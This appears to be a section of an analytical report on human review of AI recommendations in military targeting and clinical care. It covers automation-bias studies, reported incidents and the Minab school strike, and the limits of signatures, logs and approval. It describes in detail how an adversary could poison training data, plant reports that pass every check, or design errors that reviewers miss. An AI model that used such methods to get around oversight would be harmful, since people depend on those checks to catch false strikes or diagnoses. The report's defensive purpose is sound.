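*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, came closer to real strike approval than a survey on identifying aircraft by rebuilding the interface and functions of a real targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel in its two experiments showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion.

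In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, a May 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, the legal scholar Shereshevsky described an experiment conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially when collateral damage was high. More detailed information removed the difference, and there was no evidence of automation bias.

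These two accounts almost certainly describe the same research, so they should count as one piece of evidence against automation bias. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the three researchers' plan to test military personnel with intelligence from AI or human analysts. The main findings in the two accounts match, and Carnegie has updated its essay's reference to the study to reflect the study's publication.

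The comparison of approval rates is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a machine. But it shows only which source people trust more, and an officer who trusts AI less than a colleague may still approve a corrupted recommendation. General reluctance to approve AI recommendations also leads officers to reject sound ones. And if extra detail makes officers as willing to approve the software's targets as a human analyst's, an adversary who can write false details can exploit that.

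Men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the enemy also approved more strikes, according to a reader's summary posted below the abstract on Schneier on Security. None of those characteristics has anything to do with whether a target is genuine. Every participant knew that the strikes were imaginary, which could have made them more or less careful.

### Wrong advice in hospitals and offices

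The largest drop in accuracy comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
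|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists performed about equally well when the software's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that only monitored accuracy while the software was working would not learn which radiologists could catch its errors. When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time. These radiologists could see the image themselves, like an officer who has the original satellite photograph.

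Wrong advice can do harm even when consulting it is optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. The researchers gave some physicians error-free suggestions and others suggestions with clinically significant errors inserted. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial took place in Pakistan in mid-2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

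*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy to well below its level without AI.

By contrast, general cardiologists in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* caught most of the clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) produced by AMIE, a medical language model. They judged that 6.5% of its responses contained such hallucinations, and cardiologists using the model made fewer errors overall. But they often described the hallucinations as mild. One was a feature of a heart scan that the scan report didn't mention, which a doctor with the report could check.

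In one office task, how often people noticed an AI's mistake depended heavily on the type of mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. Each person saw the company's table next to the suggested figure. They caught mistyped or invented numbers 82% of the time, and genuine numbers from the wrong year or category about 77% of the time. When they had to understand the accounting rules to see the mistake, they caught only 31%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

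The same gap in knowledge made people reject correct figures. In one table, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of people accepted it.

### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they recruited different people for different tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to finish quickly. Two others gave experts tasks unlike their usual work. Studies in which experts did their usual work found much weaker bias or none. The mammogram study is an important exception, since radiologists routinely read mammograms.

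Knowledge matters more directly when it lets people answer without the model. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either people or models working alone. Much of the benefit may have come from people simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. That benefit shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

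Time has a less consistent effect. The aircraft experiments gave people only seconds, and harder, faster rounds made them more likely to change their answers. In the emissions task, people spent about 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. More time helps if a person can use it to check something, but an officer with only a summary could still miss the error after a long review.

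The Israeli experiments suggest that high stakes make people more cautious. Caution is useful when a target is false, but it does not help an officer work out which target is false. A nurse who is cautious about the triage queue may even cause harm by ignoring a correct warning.

The frequency of errors also differs between experiments and real use. The AI was wrong in 30% of the later mammograms and more than half of the scored emissions tables. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera finding that people make more automation-bias errors with software that is consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. If only one recommendation in a hundred is corrupted, reviewers may do worse than they did in these experiments, because they will have learned from the other 99 that checking rarely finds an error.

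### Errors that an adversary designs

Most of these experiments simulate accidental errors. Such errors occur wherever the software fails, so some are obvious, like a hospital bed number in the blood pressure field. An adversary can choose errors that reviewers usually miss, which in the emissions task would mean using only the type that people caught 31% of the time. An adversary can also wait until a long run of sound recommendations has built trust, much as the recommendations for the first ten mammograms did.

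Few experiments have tested such errors on people. In one, *When AI Persuades* (2026), an AI gives either a correct answer with a valid explanation or a wrong answer justified in the same format. The researchers vary how the AI frames its explanation and measure the attack's success by how much people trust the wrong answer. This isolates the effect of a persuasive explanation, but it doesn't test whether people would approve a strike or send a patient home on the AI's advice.

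Recchia and colleagues describe work by Khan and colleagues in which a language model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger models, which made the judges less accurate. The clinical trials with inserted errors are also relevant because the researchers chose mistakes that mattered and placed them in otherwise fluent advice. But none of these studies gave an adversary weeks to learn which falsehoods a particular hospital's staff would miss.

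An adversary may also want people to notice wrong recommendations. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against teams of people and AI, points out that visible mistakes make a system seem unreliable and can lead users to stop relying on it. An adversary could put obvious errors in a few entries on the strike list so that officers find them and begin to reject sound recommendations too. This attack exploits algorithm aversion and works best on attentive reviewers.

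### One thousand recommendations

As an example of imperfect review, suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations in a day and an adversary has corrupted 10 of them. The reviewers reject 60% of the corrupted recommendations and 5% of the sound ones. These rates are invented, though 60% is within the range the emissions experiment found for different errors.

The reviewers catch 6 corrupted recommendations and approve 4, and they also reject about 50 of the 990 sound ones. This reduces the corrupted share from 1% of all recommendations to about 0.4% of those approved. But only about one in nine rejected recommendations is corrupted, so a supervisor who checks the rejections will mostly find sound recommendations and may conclude that the reviewers are too strict.

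| Reviewers | Corrupted items caught | Corrupted items approved | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case: reject 60% of corrupted and 5% of sound items | 6 | 4 | About 50 |
| More suspicious: reject 80% and 20% | 8 | 2 | 198 |
| Original reviewers facing well-designed errors: reject 31% and 5% | About 3 | About 7 | About 50 |

The more suspicious reviewers catch two more corrupted items but reject about 148 more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the decision. Delaying 148 strikes to prevent two attacks on clinics may well be justified, while overruling 148 correct triage recommendations could harm more patients than it protects.

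An adversary often needs only one success. If reviewers see ten corrupted items a day and have a 60% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, at least one will get through on more than 99 days out of 100.

Twenty reviewers working eight-hour shifts without breaks would have 9.6 minutes for each of 1,000 recommendations. That is enough time to open a photograph and compare it with a map, but probably not to request a new photograph. If the software produced 4,000 recommendations a day, the same staff would have 2.4 minutes for each.

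Reviewers can examine a rejected recommendation more closely instead of refusing it outright. Spending half an hour on each of the roughly 56 rejected items would take 28 hours of staff time and cut the first review to about 7.9 minutes per item. This would recover many of the sound recommendations that were rejected, but it would not catch the four corrupted ones that reviewers had already approved.

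### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) identifies three conditions for catching an AI's errors: the error must be detectable, the person must be able to recognise it, and the available response must work. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's answer helps with detection because it gives the person something to compare the answer with.

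In both aircraft experiments, participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, and the cadets followed wrong advice fairly rarely. But nobody in either experiment saw the advice first, so the results don't show that answering first helped. The participants also had reason to doubt their first answers, because they had made them in seconds.

The method suits triage better than targeting. A nurse can assess a patient, record an urgency level, then see the software's and take a second look if the two differ. This can also expose a missing warning, because the nurse assesses the patient whether or not the software raises one. An officer would have to examine all 400 sites to get the same protection for the strike list. Analysts could more realistically assess a random sample without seeing the ranking, but a sample of 40 would have only a one-in-ten chance of including a particular hidden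 depot.

Asking the model for arguments on both sides is less demanding. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them consult a language model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall. It may still be worthwhile for a system under attack, where the corrupted cases matter most, assuming the adversary hasn't also weakened the argument for the correct answer.

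### Access to the sources

A screen may show a model's explanation beside a source, such as the original photograph. The model writes the explanation, so a corrupted model can write a false one. Because the source exists independently of the model, it can show that the model is wrong.

Explanations often fail to help people notice errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading answer about a blood disease often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. They tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or poor, so some may have doubted the advice without having a better answer.

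Sources help only if people can find and understand them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. An officer will probably look at a photograph less often if it requires logging in to another system than if it appears beside the recommendation. The emissions experiment shows that even a source on the screen is not enough for someone who does not know the rules.

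In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who checked a language model's answers by searching online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. In a system under attack, the source may also be false. If an adversary has removed the clinic from the list of protected buildings, an officer who checks the list won't find it. The most useful source is one that reached the officer by a different route from the model's data.

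### Training, incentives and warnings

Experience helps people resist wrong recommendations, but it is hard to teach in a short course. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as well as inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, also found much less automation bias at the higher training level. Yet 20 hours of instruction on AI did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI could make people rely on it more, although they compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not teach anyone. Knowledge of the task, such as what a military clinic looks like from above, may help an officer more than knowledge of how a neural network works.

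Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers, but it made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. An organisation could consider people's attitudes to AI when it chooses reviewers.

The form's design also mattered. When people had to enter the right number after marking a suggestion wrong, they marked fewer suggestions wrong and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so overall accuracy barely changed. Many approval systems similarly let an officer approve with one click but require a written justification to reject. Requiring equal work for both would remove that incentive to approve.

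Warnings about individual cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. This group scored significantly higher.

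Because the physicians received both kinds of information together, the trial can't show which one helped. The case-by-case rating seems more useful against an attack, since a system's general test score doesn't change when somebody corrupts a single answer. But a wrong green light could reassure a physician who would otherwise have checked. For example, if all the models read the same false allergy note, they might all approve the same dangerous drug.

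### Seeded false cases

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers detect errors by secretly adding false recommendations to their work. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners inspect. Adding false recommendations may also keep reviewers alert, because they see errors more often, but there is little direct evidence that it improves the review of AI recommendations.

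In the example of 1,000 recommendations, a manager might add 40 false ones a day, or two per reviewer, which would cut the time for each item from 9.6 to about 9.2 minutes. If the reviewers caught 24 of the 40, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, but with so few cases that estimate could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. Collecting 40 results for one reviewer would take 20 shifts.

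The estimate applies only to errors like the seeded ones. If the manager seeded mistyped coordinates, reviewers might catch four in five of them and still miss most of an adversary's carefully designed targets. The test would be more realistic if specialists tried to deceive the reviewers, especially if they changed their methods after each failure, as the adaptive attackers did in the prompt-injection experiments.

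Seeding also creates the risk that a reviewer will approve a false case, so the software must remove false cases before anyone orders a strike or treats a patient based on them. The list of false cases must be hidden from reviewers and protected from tampering. An adversary who added a real clinic's entry to the list could make staff dismiss a correct rejection as a successful test.

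## What happened when people approved military decisions that rested on AI?

No public evidence suggests that an adversary caused any of the best-known errors in military decisions that rested on AI. In 2026 US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a mistaken report, and missiles hit an Iranian school that a US database still listed as a military site. Journalists and researchers have also linked AI targeting to civilian deaths in Gaza and Somalia. These cases show how false information can pass through human approval, and an adversary who planted the same falsehoods would have faced the same reviewers.

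### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an analyst had produced the report with a chatbot.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (ynet, 2026) describe the sequence of events. The analyst, at Special Operations Command, gave the chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard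 intelligence report, and sent it out.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. According to CNN's story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War With China* (2026), two sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of them and a third person said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called it off.

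All of this rests on four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says that the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", which is hard to check because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The source also said the report "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done.

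Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is also unclear why officials took a second look. If a routine check caught the mistake, the review process worked, though very late. But if somebody just happened to doubt the report, the next false one might get through.

A valid signature on the model would not have prevented the mistake, since an unaltered chatbot can misidentify a cargo. CNN could not tell whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government one. If it was a commercial product the military had not approved, a rule against unapproved software might have kept its answer out of the report. But a former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are not necessarily very different, so an approved model could have made the same mistake.

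A log attached to the report might have helped. Before anyone launched an aircraft, readers would have seen that a chatbot had identified the cargo and which documents it had used. Instead, the report's familiar format made it look like ordinary analysis. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident while knowing less about the source.

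Better-informed reviewers did change the result in this case, because officials went back to the underlying intelligence. If an adversary had falsified the manifest itself, the officials would have needed separate evidence, such as port records or a photograph of the cargo being loaded.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). That is at least one every 86 seconds on average, although many teams were working at once.

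The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016 (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises a Bloomberg investigation published in September. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings at the site. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main US intelligence database, which continued to list the site as military.

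Reported death tolls for the Minab strike differ. In March, Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials who put the toll at at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In November, O'Connor gave a toll of 156, including 120 children, while Erfan found totals from 150 to 175, with at least 123 children among the dead.

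US officials have said little about the cause. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The military had not formally accepted responsibility by late September. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings were still secret on 26 November.

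Officials who took part in that unreleased investigation gave Bloomberg a more detailed explanation, blaming old intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates the case, because the Pentagon itself has not publicly blamed AI.

### The dispute over Maven's role

According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Bloomberg also found that Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

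Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets by itself and that human commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. The inquiry has published nothing to confirm this.

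These accounts are compatible, because the mistake could have been in the database for years before Maven showed the site to an officer and the officer approved it. Maven's involvement also doesn't prove that it made the strike more likely. Maven supported almost all of the roughly 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so it would probably have been involved in any mistaken strike.

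If the report about what staff expected is accurate, they relied on Maven for a check that its maker did not consider one of the product's functions. Few people were available to do that check instead. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site.

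Signing Maven's model or software would have made no difference, because the false information was in the data. Signing the database would not have helped either. The signature would have correctly shown that nobody had altered the entry since its approval, but the entry should have been corrected.

A complete log could settle much of the argument about Maven, although it could not have saved the school. It would show whether the software recommended the site, what the officer saw and how long the review took. Investigators may already have such records. As long as the Pentagon keeps its findings secret, outsiders have to choose between the accounts of anonymous officials and those of a company defending its product.

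A better-informed reviewer probably would have changed the result, since the 2018 image and the 2019 note both pointed to a school. The entry had been out of date for years, so staff could have checked it long before the war. But even a careful officer who checked only the main database would have found the same false description. An adversary could exploit this by keeping a correction out of that database.

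### Lavender

Israel's military used a system called Lavender early in the Gaza war to identify suspected members of Hamas. Keating cites an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system's decisions, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. The report relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

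The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts had to examine each target independently before a strike.

If the officers' account is right, human approval could have removed very few errors. Suppose Lavender listed 1,000 people and 100 were not militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the list in about five and a half hours. Checking only the person's sex would remove any women but none of the wrongly identified men. The 10% figure depends on who counts as a member of Hamas, and it measures errors in the system's list, not the share of strikes that killed the wrong person.

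The account seems to conflict with the experiments in which Israeli military personnel were reluctant to approve AI-recommended strikes. Those participants knew the strikes were imaginary, and no commander was demanding more targets. People who distrust software in a survey may still approve its recommendations when their unit expects them to.

Model signing does not address the reported errors, because nobody has suggested that Lavender was running altered software. A log of review times would be far more useful. It could show whether officers typically took 20 seconds or 20 minutes, a central question in the dispute, and a commander could have used it to intervene during the war. An officer with more information, such as a recent intercept or a second source on the person's identity, might have caught some of the errors.

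### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting have long argued that it makes strikes more accurate and so spares civilians. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, looked for signs of this in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) starts from the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that US forces introduced Maven's computer vision there in December 2017. The software detected people and vehicles in drone footage. Maven became the targeting platform used against Iran years later.

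The study compares Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the main figures. The deaths per strike and the changes in the last column are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
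| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike, which a few especially deadly strikes could have caused. Maven may still have contributed to the increase in deaths, since software that finds more targets may also lead to more strikes.

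The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities (The Intercept, 2020). This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The looser rules could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, with or without AI. They took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period covers both the old and new rules.

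Counts of civilian deaths are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions there since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, including deaths the US military confirmed and deaths that local sources reported and Airwars judged fairly well supported. The military's total is 5. US Africa Command once claimed that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had not killed a single civilian, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. There would be almost no harm to compare if we used those official figures.

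To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would have to compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon keeps the information needed for that comparison classified. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a companion article in The Intercept, concedes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". The article's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is better supported than the link its headline suggests between AI and the rise in civilian deaths.

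Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most US surveillance focused on Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he was being driven home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians and never released the results of a second review.

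If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. A signature would only have confirmed which model found the vehicle. To avoid the mistake, the commander needed to know who was inside, which the detection could not show. For Somalia, a complete log would at least show which of the 153 strikes used Maven, so researchers could make the comparison that is now impossible.

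### The case for AI as a check

People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

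Software could challenge some of them. It could compare every entry in a target database with the latest satellite image, and search unconnected systems for notes like the one from 2019. A small staff could not do this by hand for 1,000 targets in a day. US commanders make a broader argument for AI. Cooper said in March that AI tools helped leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster.

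Central Command has since put part of this into practice. After the Minab strike, it worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also get more information from public sources, and the command has strengthened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

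Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself. If it flags an old entry and nobody updates the record, the same error can return in the next target list. Public sources also give an adversary more material to falsify. Iran could post pictures that make a barracks look like a school, and the new checks might then protect the barracks. Now that Maven can flag inconsistencies, staff also have more reason to assume a target is valid when it flags nothing, even if the newer images are missing or false.

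Lewis warns that AI will speed up old errors if it merely copies how armed forces already work, and considers checking the results afterwards most important. Such a check could involve giving the revised Maven old target files with known mistakes, including the Minab file, and counting how many it flags. The press accounts of the changes mention no such test and give no error rates from before or after.

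## How much do the safeguards protect when they are combined?

Signatures, attestation, logs and human approval stop different attacks, so an organisation that uses all four is better protected than one that relies on any of them alone. How much better depends on how often a single attack gets past several safeguards at once.

The table shows how each safeguard performs at the seven points where an adversary could corrupt the strike list. The ratings are for a system in which the server checks a signature on the model and its settings before loading them, headquarters checks the server's attestation, an independent auditor holds the log's checkpoints, and an officer approves every strike. "Prevents" means the safeguard can stop the attack before a strike. "Detects" means it can reveal the attack, sometimes only after the strike, and "misses" means it does neither.

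| Point of attack | Signature | Attestation | Log | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Misses: the developer signs the poisoned model | Misses: the server loads the approved model | Misses: the entries look normal | May prevent a false strike; misses a hidden site |
| Model weights | Prevents a swap after signing; misses one before it | Detects weights that differ from the approved ones | Detects a wrong hash, usually afterwards | May prevent a false strike; misses a hidden site |
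| Deployment | Prevents altered files from loading; misses an old signed version | Detects unapproved software | Detects a wrong version, usually afterwards | May prevent a false strike; misses a hidden site |
| Live inputs | Misses: sensor data is not part of the model | Misses: the approved model processes the false data | Misses: it accurately records the false data | May prevent, if the officer has another source |
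| Stored documents | Misses: it covers only the model's files | Misses: the documents load later | Detects an edit if it holds the earlier hash; misses a document that was false from the start | May prevent, if the officer has another source |
| Displayed answer | Misses: the tampering comes after the model has run | Detects a change if the server signs its answers and a trusted computer checks them | Detects a change if it records both the answer and the screen | Mostly misses: the officer sees only the altered list |
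| Log | Misses: the log is not part of the model | Misses: someone can alter entries after the approved software writes them | Detects changed entries; misses events that nobody recorded | Misses: the approval comes first |

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. If staff specify the exact hash of the approved version, the server will also refuse older versions. If they sign each stored document, a later edit to the list of protected buildings will be detectable. Signing the camera's data would expose a photograph that somebody altered in transit, but it would not expose a plywood decoy of a launcher that the camera had photographed.

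Only the officer can act against poisoned training data or false live inputs before the strike, and the officer cannot consider a site that the software leaves out. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) distinguishes this problem from automation bias, because the software removes the other options before the officer starts to choose.

### A planted report that passes every check

Suppose an enemy wants the officer to bomb a clinic. A false informant reports that trucks are delivering rockets at night to a building on the edge of a town. The trucks are bringing medicine, and the building is a clinic that opened last month and is not yet on the list of protected buildings.

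1. The server checks the signature on the model, which is valid.
2. Headquarters checks the attestation, which matches the approved software.
3. Staff file the report, and a drone photographs trucks outside the building. The model combines the two and ranks the site third, with 88% confidence and two sources.
4. The log records the report, the photograph, the ranking and the model's hash. The auditor receives a checkpoint.
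5. The officer opens both sources, finds that they agree with the summary, and approves the strike.

Nobody altered a file, and all four safeguards worked as designed. The entry lists two sources, but the photograph shows only trucks, and the claim that they carry rockets comes only from the report. Afterwards, investigators would use the log to trace the claim to the informant. To prevent the strike, the officer needed a source that did not depend on the informant, such as an aid agency working in the town, which the officer could have called.

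### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one fault or attack defeats several safeguards at once. In *Common Cause Failures*, the reliability engineer Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. For example, two pressure sensors connected to the same pipe opening can both fail when dirt blocks it. The dirt is the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. In the attack on the clinic, the root cause is the false report, and the coupling factor is that the model and the officer both relied on it.

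Suppose two checks each miss 40% of attacks. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Engineers usually allow for shared misses with the beta factor, β, which is the share of each check's misses that come from a cause defeating both. If p is the miss rate of each check, the standard formula is

P(both miss) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here βp is the chance of a shared miss, and the squared term is the chance that both checks miss for separate reasons.

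| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Calculation | Attacks that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 + 0.4² | 16% |
| 5% | 0.02 + 0.38² | 16.4% |
| Half | 0.2 + 0.2² | 24% |
| All | 0.4 + 0² | 40% |

In the last row the second check adds nothing, because it misses exactly the attacks that the first one misses.

For simplicity, the model gives both checks the same miss rate and assumes that a shared cause always defeats every check, even when there are three or more. The formula is also an approximation for rare failures. In the third row, a shared cause defeats both checks in 20 of 100 attacks. Each check misses a quarter of the remaining 80, which is 20, and the other check also misses about a quarter of those, or 5. The exact total is therefore 25.

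Rausand criticises the model for keeping each check's total miss rate fixed, so that lowering β turns shared misses into independent ones instead of removing them. If an organisation eliminated the shared cause in the third row, each check might miss only 20% of attacks, and both together 4%.

Values of β for industrial equipment are low. The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses a checklist of about 40 questions to estimate β, which gives between 1% and 10% for sensors. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) notes that β is larger when components share their environment, design or maintenance. These figures describe equipment that breaks by accident, so they shouldn't be applied to an adversary looking for a cause that defeats both checks. If two reviewers rely on the same document store, β for a well-planted report is probably close to 100%, even if their ordinary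 mistakes rarely coincide.

### Different data, models, suppliers and people

A second check helps to the extent that it uses different data, models, suppliers and people from the first. Rausand advises finding coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same software, staff, procedures, interface or location.

How the checks should differ from each other depends on the attack. A second vendor's model could expose a backdoor in the first, but it would make the same mistake about the clinic if it read the same false report. A second officer may catch something the first missed through inattention, but not a reordered list if both use the same screen. A separate supplier of satellite images may reveal an altered photograph, but its own images would show the same plywood launcher.

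Comparing complete rankings from two models could also expose the hidden depot. If one model ranks the depot fourth and the other ranks it forty-third, staff have a reason to look at it. The rankings will differ for many sites even without manipulation, so someone has to decide how large a difference justifies a review.

Talbert describes a training exercise in which data from another sensor helped an analyst find something that AI software had missed. The software was monitoring hotel cameras and failed to track a role-player who left by a side exit, head down and in a simple disguise. It gave that camera's video a lower priority. When data from the other sensor suggested that the person had left, the analyst rewound the video and recognised the person's uneven walk.

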